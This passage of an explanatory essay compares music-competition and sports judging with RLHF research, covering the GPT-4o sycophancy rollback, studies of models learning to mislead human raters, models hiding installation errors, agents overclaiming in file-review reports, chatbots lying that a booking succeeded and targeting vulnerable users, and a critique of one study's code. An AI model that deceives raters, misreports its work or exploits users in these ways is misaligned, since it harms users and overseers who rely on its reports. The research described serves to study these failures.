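| Mehr and colleagues, winner and runner-up | 50 | 51 | 45 | 43 |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and eliminated player | 50 | 45 | 68 | 64 |
| Samma and colleagues, brass band musicians | 33 | 37 | 39 | 37 |
| Samma and colleagues, other musicians | 33 | 50 | 29 | 32 |
| Samma and colleagues, non-musicians | 33 | 43 | 36 | 38 |
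| Vogt and colleagues, mostly non-violinists | 33 | 51 | 35 | 38 |

Tsay's result has been repeated with her own clips, although the advantage over chance was much smaller the second time. With other clips, some studies find the effect and others don't. Mehr and colleagues suspected that differences in camera angle and dress had revealed the winners, and predicted that the effect would vanish with better-matched recordings. The violin study used more closely matched recordings and found the effect at nearly full strength, which counts against that explanation. But each participant judged only two sets of silent clips, and all the sets came from four competitions, so a different four might have given another result. For ensembles, *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* (Wilbiks and Yi, 2022) reused the clips from Tsay's follow-up study, and its 96 novices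 scored 35%, hardly better than guessing.

The gap in quality between performers may matter more than the camerawork. When Mehr and colleagues compared winners with players eliminated earlier, people identified the winners well from sound but no better than chance from silent video. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) varied the gap, using piano and the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk instrument. As predicted, people judged closely matched pianists more accurately from silent video, and shamisen players of clearly different standard more accurately from sound. The predictions for unequal pianists and closely matched shamisen players failed.

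One of Tsay's experiments complicates this account. She paired six-second clips of top-ten orchestras with clips of regional or university ones, a gap that should be easy to hear. Listeners picked the top-ten orchestra 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and viewers of silent video picked it 64% of the time. The viewers may have been responding to grander halls and better filming as much as to the playing. Six seconds may also be too short to judge an orchestra by ear, but longer clips don't always help. In *Sound Judgment* (Scannell, 2014), a student thesis that preceded the 2018 study, undergraduates given a full minute of each pianist did no better than chance, with or without sound.

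Even the viewers who did well with silent video may only have been ruling out the weakest player rather than recognising the winner. Mehr and colleagues point out that someone who always spots the weakest of three players and guesses between the other two will pick the winner half the time. That is about the best score viewers achieved in any of the three-way tests.

### Experts, novices and the original jury

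General musical skill does little to help people pick these winners by ear. Tsay's professionals did no better than her novices, and a test of musical hearing did not predict success in the first two experiments by Mehr and colleagues. Experience with the specific kind of music may help a little. The brass band musicians, most of whom had played in band competitions, were the only group in that study to beat chance by sound alone, at 39%. In the violin study, professional violinists and violists also did better by ear, but only six took part.

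Samma and colleagues conclude that the visual effect appears in musicians from outside the genre and is absent in non-musicians. The evidence for its absence in non-musicians is weak, because only 18 of them saw the silent clips, and their score of 43% is closer to the other musicians' 50% than to chance. A larger group might well have shown the effect.

None of these experiments measured how well anyone recognises merit. According to an article in The Conversation soon after Tsay's paper appeared, her participants scored a point when they agreed with the jury, whether or not the jury was right. Finalists at this level are nearly equal, and judges often disagree about them. If looks swayed the jurors, a viewer swayed by the same looks scores a point for sharing their bias.

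Tsay told WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013) that the original judges had "heavily overweighted visual information". In the same interview she said that passion and involvement, which viewers can see, are part of a good performance. These claims are in tension, because if visible passion is part of merit, jurors who respond to it are doing their job, and the silent video shows some merit that the sound recording omits. Whether the jury erred depends on what the competition is meant to reward, which the scores in the table can't settle.

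The jurors could see and hear the players, yet participants whose clips had both video and sound usually matched the jurors' verdicts no better than chance. If sight determines a juror's verdict even when the music is playing, it should have determined the participants' choices too. Perhaps people who can hear the music try to judge by it, and six seconds is too little to go on, whereas jurors listen for much longer. If so, the jurors were using evidence that the clips left out, and we learn less from the experiments about how they decided.

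A meta-analysis by Platz and Kopiez, which Vogt and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence that seeing a musician changes how people rate the performance. Across 15 studies with 1,298 participants, people rated performances about half a standard deviation higher when they could see as well as hear them. A competition could test whether this changes who wins by having two juries judge the same final, one of them behind a screen.

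### A playing order drawn by lot

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels is a better test of experts, because its jurors hear full performances and their ranking matters to the players. Its finalists play on six consecutive nights, two each night, in an order drawn by lot. The draw doesn't change how good a pianist is, so over many years the order should be unrelated to the ranking.

The playing order does influence the results, however, even though nobody is using it to persuade the jurors. *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2003) examined eleven consecutive piano competitions and found that the playing order was correlated with the results. *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) had already found strong evidence of bias in the rankings of the piano and violin contests between 1956 and 1999. A later article,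 *Expert Judgment vs. Public Opinion*, also calls the influence of order systematic. Jurors may hold back high marks early in the week, or remember most clearly whom they heard last.

Ginsburgh and van Ours mainly wanted to know how the ranking affects pianists' later careers. Highly ranked pianists go on to better careers, but this could be because the ranking helps them or because they play better. The draw offers a way to tell, since a lucky slot raises a pianist's ranking but not their talent. If lucky pianists also have better careers, the ranking itself must have helped.

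Drawing lots stops anyone from choosing a favourable position, as film studios do with their release dates, but it doesn't make the ranking more accurate.

### Discarding the highest and lowest scores

Many sports try to limit biased judging by dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) reports the first evidence from real contests on whether this changes how judges score. The study covers freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow and each judge marks the run out of 100. Until 2018, a panel had five judges and every score counted. From the 2018/19 season, panels usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest scores no longer counted.

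The data cover 29,383 scores from 73 competitions. Under the old rule, judges scored skiers from their own country 0.365 points higher than the other judges did for the same run. Under the new rule the difference was 0.125 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall of 0.24 points is not statistically significant either, so the data don't establish that the rule worked. They are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 0.6 points to a slight rise.

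The results were more encouraging in men's finals, where favouritism fell from 0.635 points to 0.105, a significant change. Judges also became less likely to give their compatriots the panel's highest score. But in women's finals the estimate hardly changed, from 0.477 to 0.468. Krumer and colleagues show that the extra judge could account for at most a fifth of the reduction in measured bias, and they credit the new rule with most of the rest. But there were other changes at about the same time, including a new automatic alert for scores far out of line with the others. Snowboard halfpipe has always dropped the extreme scores, so comparing the two sports might help separate these causes.

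Discarding scores directly affects the result even if judges behave as before. Suppose five judges give a run 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92, and a sixth thinks it is worth 90 but wants to help the skier. If every score counts, giving 99 instead of 90 raises the average from 90 to 91.5. If the highest and lowest scores are dropped, it raises the average only to 90.5, because the 99 is discarded but the 92 now counts. Giving 92 would also raise the average to 90.5 under this rule, but only to about 90.3 if every score counted. Dropping the highest and lowest scores therefore limits the effect of an extreme score but can slightly increase the effect of a small exaggeration. The favouritism in these panels was small on average, so any benefit would have to come mainly from judges becoming more careful, which is possible because the published results mark the discarded scores.

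The method also works only if most of the panel is unbiased. It suits a sport in which one judge in six may favour a compatriot, but it can't correct a bias that the whole panel shares. Of the reviewers who saw Vernon Smith's name on the finance paper, 59% recommended acceptance or only minor changes, compared with 10% of those who saw Inoua's. Discarding the kindest and harshest reports in each group would have left most of that difference.

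## The disputed finding that training on human approval teaches models to mislead

In the experiments on peer review and music, a researcher chose the famous name or the silent clip, but in RLHF nobody has to choose how to influence the judges. If an invented quotation raises the reward score, the model will learn to invent quotations, even if no developer wanted it to. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) links his warning to models that are learning to game their grading.

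Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human raters in their experiments. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's work before and after its training. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used a set of reading questions called QuALITY, each about a passage of a little under 4,000 words. The researchers kept two of the four possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. In the second task, from a benchmark called APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

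The researchers trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, and tried two rewards for the questions and one for the programs. One reward model for the questions was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, so it predicted which answers users prefer in general. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. This crude proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

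Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. Reading the whole passage at a normal speed would take about 15 minutes, so they had to search it for the relevant part. They had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

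Training made the judges more approving and less accurate:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

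The models' true accuracy barely changed. The false positive rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows whether the errors became more convincing. It rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reward and by 18.3 for programs. In both cases, judges accepted about 60% more wrong outputs than before. After training with the first reward, the judges of the questions were wrong more than half the time.

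The judges used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the result. A few gullible people don't explain it either, since error rates rose for at least 71% of the judges in each case. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten judges and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

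Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

### How the errors became harder to spot

The model's argument works as framing, because it doesn't change whether the chosen answer is right. The models invented supporting evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and their logical gaps were subtler. In one case about the effects of making journals free to read, the trained model made up a passage full of economic statistics. A judge agreed with the wrong answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

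Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, they could pass every test the judges thought of, usually three to five. They were also harder to read, with fewer small, separate functions. On one problem, the judges caught the error in the earlier model's clearly laid out program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Much of this would be expected from a reward for passing two easy tests, because the judges' own tests were easy too.

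Other researchers had already produced misleading models on purpose, by telling them to deceive or by rewarding deception. Wen and colleagues said their result was more worrying because it came from an ordinary training procedure. They also said that one detection method, which had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model, did little better than chance on code from theirs. Later debate was mostly about whether the training procedure was ordinary.

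### What the re-examination found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, in the blog track of the same conference in 2026. They had meant to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the original code on the reading questions, a trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Some runs produced a model that almost always chose A, and others produced one that almost always chose B. The starting model that the original team had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

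Chandna and colleagues then read the code and found two faults that affected the questions. First, during training the model saw only the opening 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked another model, GPT-4o, to check the shortened passages, it judged that 88.6% of the training questions could not be settled from them, so the model being trained usually had to guess.

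Second, neither reward model saw any of the passage during this training. Each received the question, the two answers and the argument, and could not check the argument it was scoring. In terms of the hundred-entrant model, the score depended on persuasiveness and almost not at all on merit, which the contestants had little chance of improving anyway.

The paper does not explain either point. A table in its appendix does not list the passage among the first reward model's inputs, but it also does not list it among the inputs of the model in training, which did see part of it, so even a careful reader could not tell from the table what each model saw.

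The programming task had milder faults. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit may encourage dense code, one of the things that made the trained model's programs hard to judge. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task with these faults repaired, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults accounted for most of the effect on programs.

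### One repaired experiment

They did repair one of the three cases, the reading questions with the general reward model. They first used the original code to reproduce the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because the original could not process such long texts. They also instructed the model to reason before answering, and the reward model to look for correct answers and distrust quotations that were not in the story.

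After these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The original model had stayed at about 50%. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training improved the answers.

In a further test, the researchers kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone cannot explain the original decline. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, and the experiment did not separate the two. Each run took eight expensive processors about three days, and the team had a small academic budget.

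More importantly, no people judged the answers from the repaired model. Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the reward rose and accuracy fell, but the original claim was that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy and that people accepted more of the errors. In the run with the shortened stories, the reward still rose while accuracy stayed near chance, so its answers might have fooled people as much as the original answers did. Even the accurate model may have become more convincing when it was wrong.

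That would matter less if the model were wrong less often. Suppose people accepted 46.7% of the repaired model's errors before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study with the Chatbot Arena reward. Before training, 51% of its answers were wrong, so about 24% of all its answers would have been both wrong and accepted. After training, only 28% were wrong, so that share would have fallen to about 20%. A user who relied on the model would be slightly better off, although the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

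### The original team's reply

The original team stood by their claim in the same article. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to study training under poor supervision. They had withheld the passage from the first reward model, they said, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They argued that shortening long texts is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. They also said they had not told the models to deceive, shown them examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it.

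The last point is partly reasonable, because real raters are hurried and a reward model that learned from them will share some of their ignorance. But a hurried rater with the passage can still look up a suspicious quotation, and a reward model without the passage cannot. The time limit also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. A model that cannot find the right answer can win approval only by persuasion, so hiding the text made the result much more likely.

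Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They say products trained on users' reactions have already done so, and they consider it plausible that future models will mislead raters too. But they object that the original experiments show little about how often ordinary training on paid raters' verdicts teaches models to mislead.

Nobody has challenged the finding that people working for a bonus accepted far more of these particular models' errors after the models were trained. The programming result is weaker but still stands, because its reward, based on passing two easy tests, could at least partly detect bad programs. The reading results are better evidence for a narrower claim, that a model will learn to persuade if it can't find the right answer and its judge can't check. They no longer support the broader claim that standard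 RLHF makes models misleading.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The theory behind the worry also centers on whether a judge can check the work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of what an AI system does. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can add a short command that hides any error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, and the rater can't tell the hidden failure from an installation the assistant never attempted.

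An example with invented numbers shows how training on human approval can reward concealment. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the user, an open failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because she will rely on software that doesn't work. If she sees a log with no error message and thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure, she values it at −0.8. She therefore prefers it to an honest error message at −5, and training on her preferences teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Training would favour the honest message only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 62.5%.

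The general argument starts from an identity:

perceived value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases the value that raters perceive in a model's behaviour, which can differ from its true value. If no behaviour is best by both standards, the one raters would score highest has a higher perceived value and a lower true value than the one that is really best. Raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove that the model must then do at least one of two things. In what they call deceptive inflation, it gains approval by making raters overestimate its work. In overjustification, it gives up some true value to stop raters from underestimating its work.

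In one example of overjustification, an assistant installs a package that normally produces no message when it succeeds. A distrustful rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. Training then favours an option that prints a long log, even though the user would prefer not to see it. Suspicion protects the rater from hidden failures but adds a burden to honest work. Similarly, the distributor of an excellent film has to pay for a campaign when voters assume that any film without one is weak.

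The theorem does not give the size of either effect, and it assumes a single rater with fixed values and an unlimited supply of comparisons. The original reading experiment fits the theory loosely, because a judge's acceptance of a wrong answer is a case of overestimation. But those judges had the whole passage and not enough time to read it, which is not quite the same as being unable to see it.

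If developers knew what a rater believes on seeing each log, they could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, a corrected version of RLHF found the best behaviour in three, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. But developers rarely know raters' beliefs this well, and sometimes even that knowledge would not be enough. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so developers can't learn from her preferences how much she minds the command.

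Agents that work for long periods create many chances for this kind of mistake, because the user often sees little more than a final report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models on reviews of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file it was asked to read, and in 80.4% of those runs, its report claimed a complete review or left out the gap. More than half of all runs therefore produced a misleading report. The study did not examine the models' training, so approval may not be the cause, and an agent could also have lost track of what it had read. But a rater who saw only such reports would often reward unfinished work.

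### Learning which users to target

Chatbot users usually reveal more about themselves to the model than paid raters do, and developers have a reason to train on users' reactions because thumbs-up ratings are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3, had other models play the users, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that these simulated users rated especially well or badly.

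In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs and approved if it encouraged those urges, so it learned to encourage them.

In one version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when the susceptible users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement almost exclusively to them. Training would favour this because it wins the most approval. If every user approves only of the kind of answer she prefers, sound advice for everyone wins 98% approval, harmful encouragement for everyone wins 2%, and giving each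 group what it prefers wins 100%. The model learned to target the susceptible users even though, by this calculation, doing so gains only two percentage points over giving everyone sound advice.

This targeting closely resembles an awards campaign aimed at particular voters, such as Miramax's screenings in Aspen and at a retirement home, except that it resulted from training and nobody planned it. It was also hard to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, because those tests do not simulate such users.

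Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, with disappointing results. One was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The other was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. The second model had failed to remove conversations that used this subtler tactic, so training rewarded it.

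The experiment shows what training can do with susceptible users, but not how many real users are susceptible. The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulation, and in the therapy setting the background descriptions hinted that some users were gullible or dependent. The result held without those hints, and harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way. Micah Carroll, a co-author of the paper on targeting, later helped write the critique that weakened that evidence.

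They also explain why the finding may not carry over to paid raters. A model that knows nothing about the individual rater can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. It can't flatter only the 2% who will reward it, and a trick that annoys most raters will lower its score.

### Evidence from newer models

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained newer models to persuade. Their Qwen3 models played the prosecutor in 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey, the earliest from 1674, and another model played a juror. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the prosecutor raised the juror's belief that a conviction was right. When that belief began at 10%, the smaller model raised it to 59% on average before training and to 96% afterwards. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to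 more than six.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the law forces the prosecutor to report honestly, but nothing forced the prosecutors in this experiment to do so. They had the full list of evidence, so missing text can't explain what they invented, as it may have in the reading experiment. But this experiment doesn't retest RLHF on human raters, because no person judged anything and the reward ignored whether the defendant was guilty. A reward model trained on human verdicts usually gives at least some weight to accuracy.

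Not all of the invented claims were deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising the false ones. Honest methods such as logical argument also persuaded the juror. The best compromise between honesty and persuasiveness came from combining instructions on acceptable methods with honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. Training the models to detect fabrication did not reliably make them more honest.

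Many recent models can also exploit vulnerable people without special training if a business gives them a hidden goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option the models would not otherwise recommend. One customer asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and mentioned that money was extremely tight. The assistant recommended the refund every time when it had no hidden goal, but when given one, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

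Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or money problems in this way. Among the nine open models, the rate of such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was not an issue. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to be exploited than those who claimed some knowledge. Jiang and colleagues studied models that were following instructions, so their results don't show that models learn from feedback to target people. GPT-6.1-sol mostly did not comply, pushing the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever form the instruction took.

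## The GPT-4o update that users approved and OpenAI withdrew

Williams and colleagues showed that training on users' reactions can teach a chatbot to please people at their own expense, but their users were AI models. In April 2025 OpenAI had a related problem with real users, after adding their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for training GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. People who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone on 25 April, but began to withdraw it three days later.

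OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### Release and withdrawal

Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. One version, known inside OpenAI as HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. HH had also done well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions.

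OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says they worried mostly about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true only if that discussion never became part of the formal review.

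No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed the model in its guidelines to avoid it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. When good test results conflicted with the impressions of a few testers, OpenAI went with the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the chatbot called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI acknowledged more serious faults, including answers that fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

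Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and that previous version, GG, was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

It is not obvious why a version that did well in trials drew so many complaints within two days. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that pleases someone in the first answer may annoy them by the twentieth. Trial results are also averages, so a minority who hated the new tone would barely affect them. But the people who complained online were not a random sample, and most users may still have preferred HH on the day OpenAI withdrew it.

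### How approval could outweigh the other signals

During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like them. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each score gets.

OpenAI states as fact that the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is an inference. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy in combination. It believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked, but this conclusion appears to come from the same internal review. OpenAI has not published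 an experiment that retrains the model without the new signal, which would test the explanation directly.

An example with invented numbers shows why the explanation is plausible. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer still leads by 0.06 (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5). At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.01, and training starts to favour flattery. Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If a second new signal also scored the flattering answer 0.5 higher, and each new signal made up 20% of the total, the flattering answer would lead by 0.08.

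*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how the weight placed on user reactions affected a chatbot trained partly to earn "love" reactions. Messages that earned them had often ended with a phrase like "bye, sending love!" The share of answers containing "bye" was 0.72% before this training, 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reactions and 2.8% with a heavy one. Only the heavily weighted model began to say goodbye repeatedly, so the researchers could limit the damage by trying several weights, though excessive agreement is harder to notice than excessive goodbyes.

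OpenAI's A/B tests also measured much the same user approval that the new training signal rewarded, because they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A version that had learned to win approval without being more useful would pass them easily. The staff testers were the main independent check, because they could dislike an answer that most users would have approved.

According to OpenAI, nobody set out to flatter users, which is the main difference from an awards campaign. Film companies also copied methods that had won, but they did so knowingly.

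*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that many people thought the flattery was a deliberate business decision to keep users engaged, while others saw it as a by-product of training. OpenAI did have a commercial interest, since the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April. The company could have wanted people to return without deciding to flatter them, but it chose what to reward and overrode the staff who objected.

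The difference also affects the remedy. The Academy can forbid publicists to write to voters, but OpenAI had no such campaigner to restrain, so it had to change what it rewarded or what it tested.

### Earlier evidence that agreement wins approval

OpenAI had reason to expect the problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27%.

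To find out whether human raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though it did not always rank first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

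A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive false answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

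These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. The false answers were unusually strong, because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The human result is therefore evidence about persuasion more than flattery. It shows that a well-written falsehood can beat a correction even among people who did not already believe it. A user who does believe it might be easier to persuade.

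Training on such preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. Some kinds rose during Claude 2's actual preference training, but the model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined the human comparisons (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They point out that agreeing with a user is often right, so they also judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They studied three datasets: the one Sharma and colleagues had used, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has comparisons from five countries. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets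 and 52% in the third. Much of this preference came from cases where the user's claim deserved agreement.

The exceptions matter for leaderboards and for training on users' votes. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, it won 2.3 points less often. The two projects recruited different people, and Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions.

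Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from human feedback because raters generally prefer flattery. That seems right about raters, but a weak preference can still have a strong effect. A reward model that learns a 59% preference gives the agreeable answer a slightly higher score. If the two answers are otherwise equal, training then pushes towards the agreeable one every time, not 59% of the time.

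Sycophancy can also arise without human approval. The Meta team asked a model to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured their opposites. The difference was modest but in the same direction for all 20 values. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for a warm manner raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 when the user stated a belief. A developer who only wants a friendlier personality, as OpenAI did in April, may also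 get a model that agrees more.

### What flattering answers do to users

Experiments on advice about personal conflicts give some reason to doubt that users' approval is the best available measure of whether a chatbot serves them, even if people are entitled to one they enjoy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but eleven AI models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

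The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower endorsed participants scored than those who were criticised, on scales from 1 to 7.

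| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the advice | Likely to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

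Participants gave better ratings to the flattering advice, which made them less willing to make amends. Telling them an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgment. A warm tone made no clear difference to that influence. Participants often described the flattering model as objective or fair, which suggests many did not recognise the flattery and so could not have marked it down.

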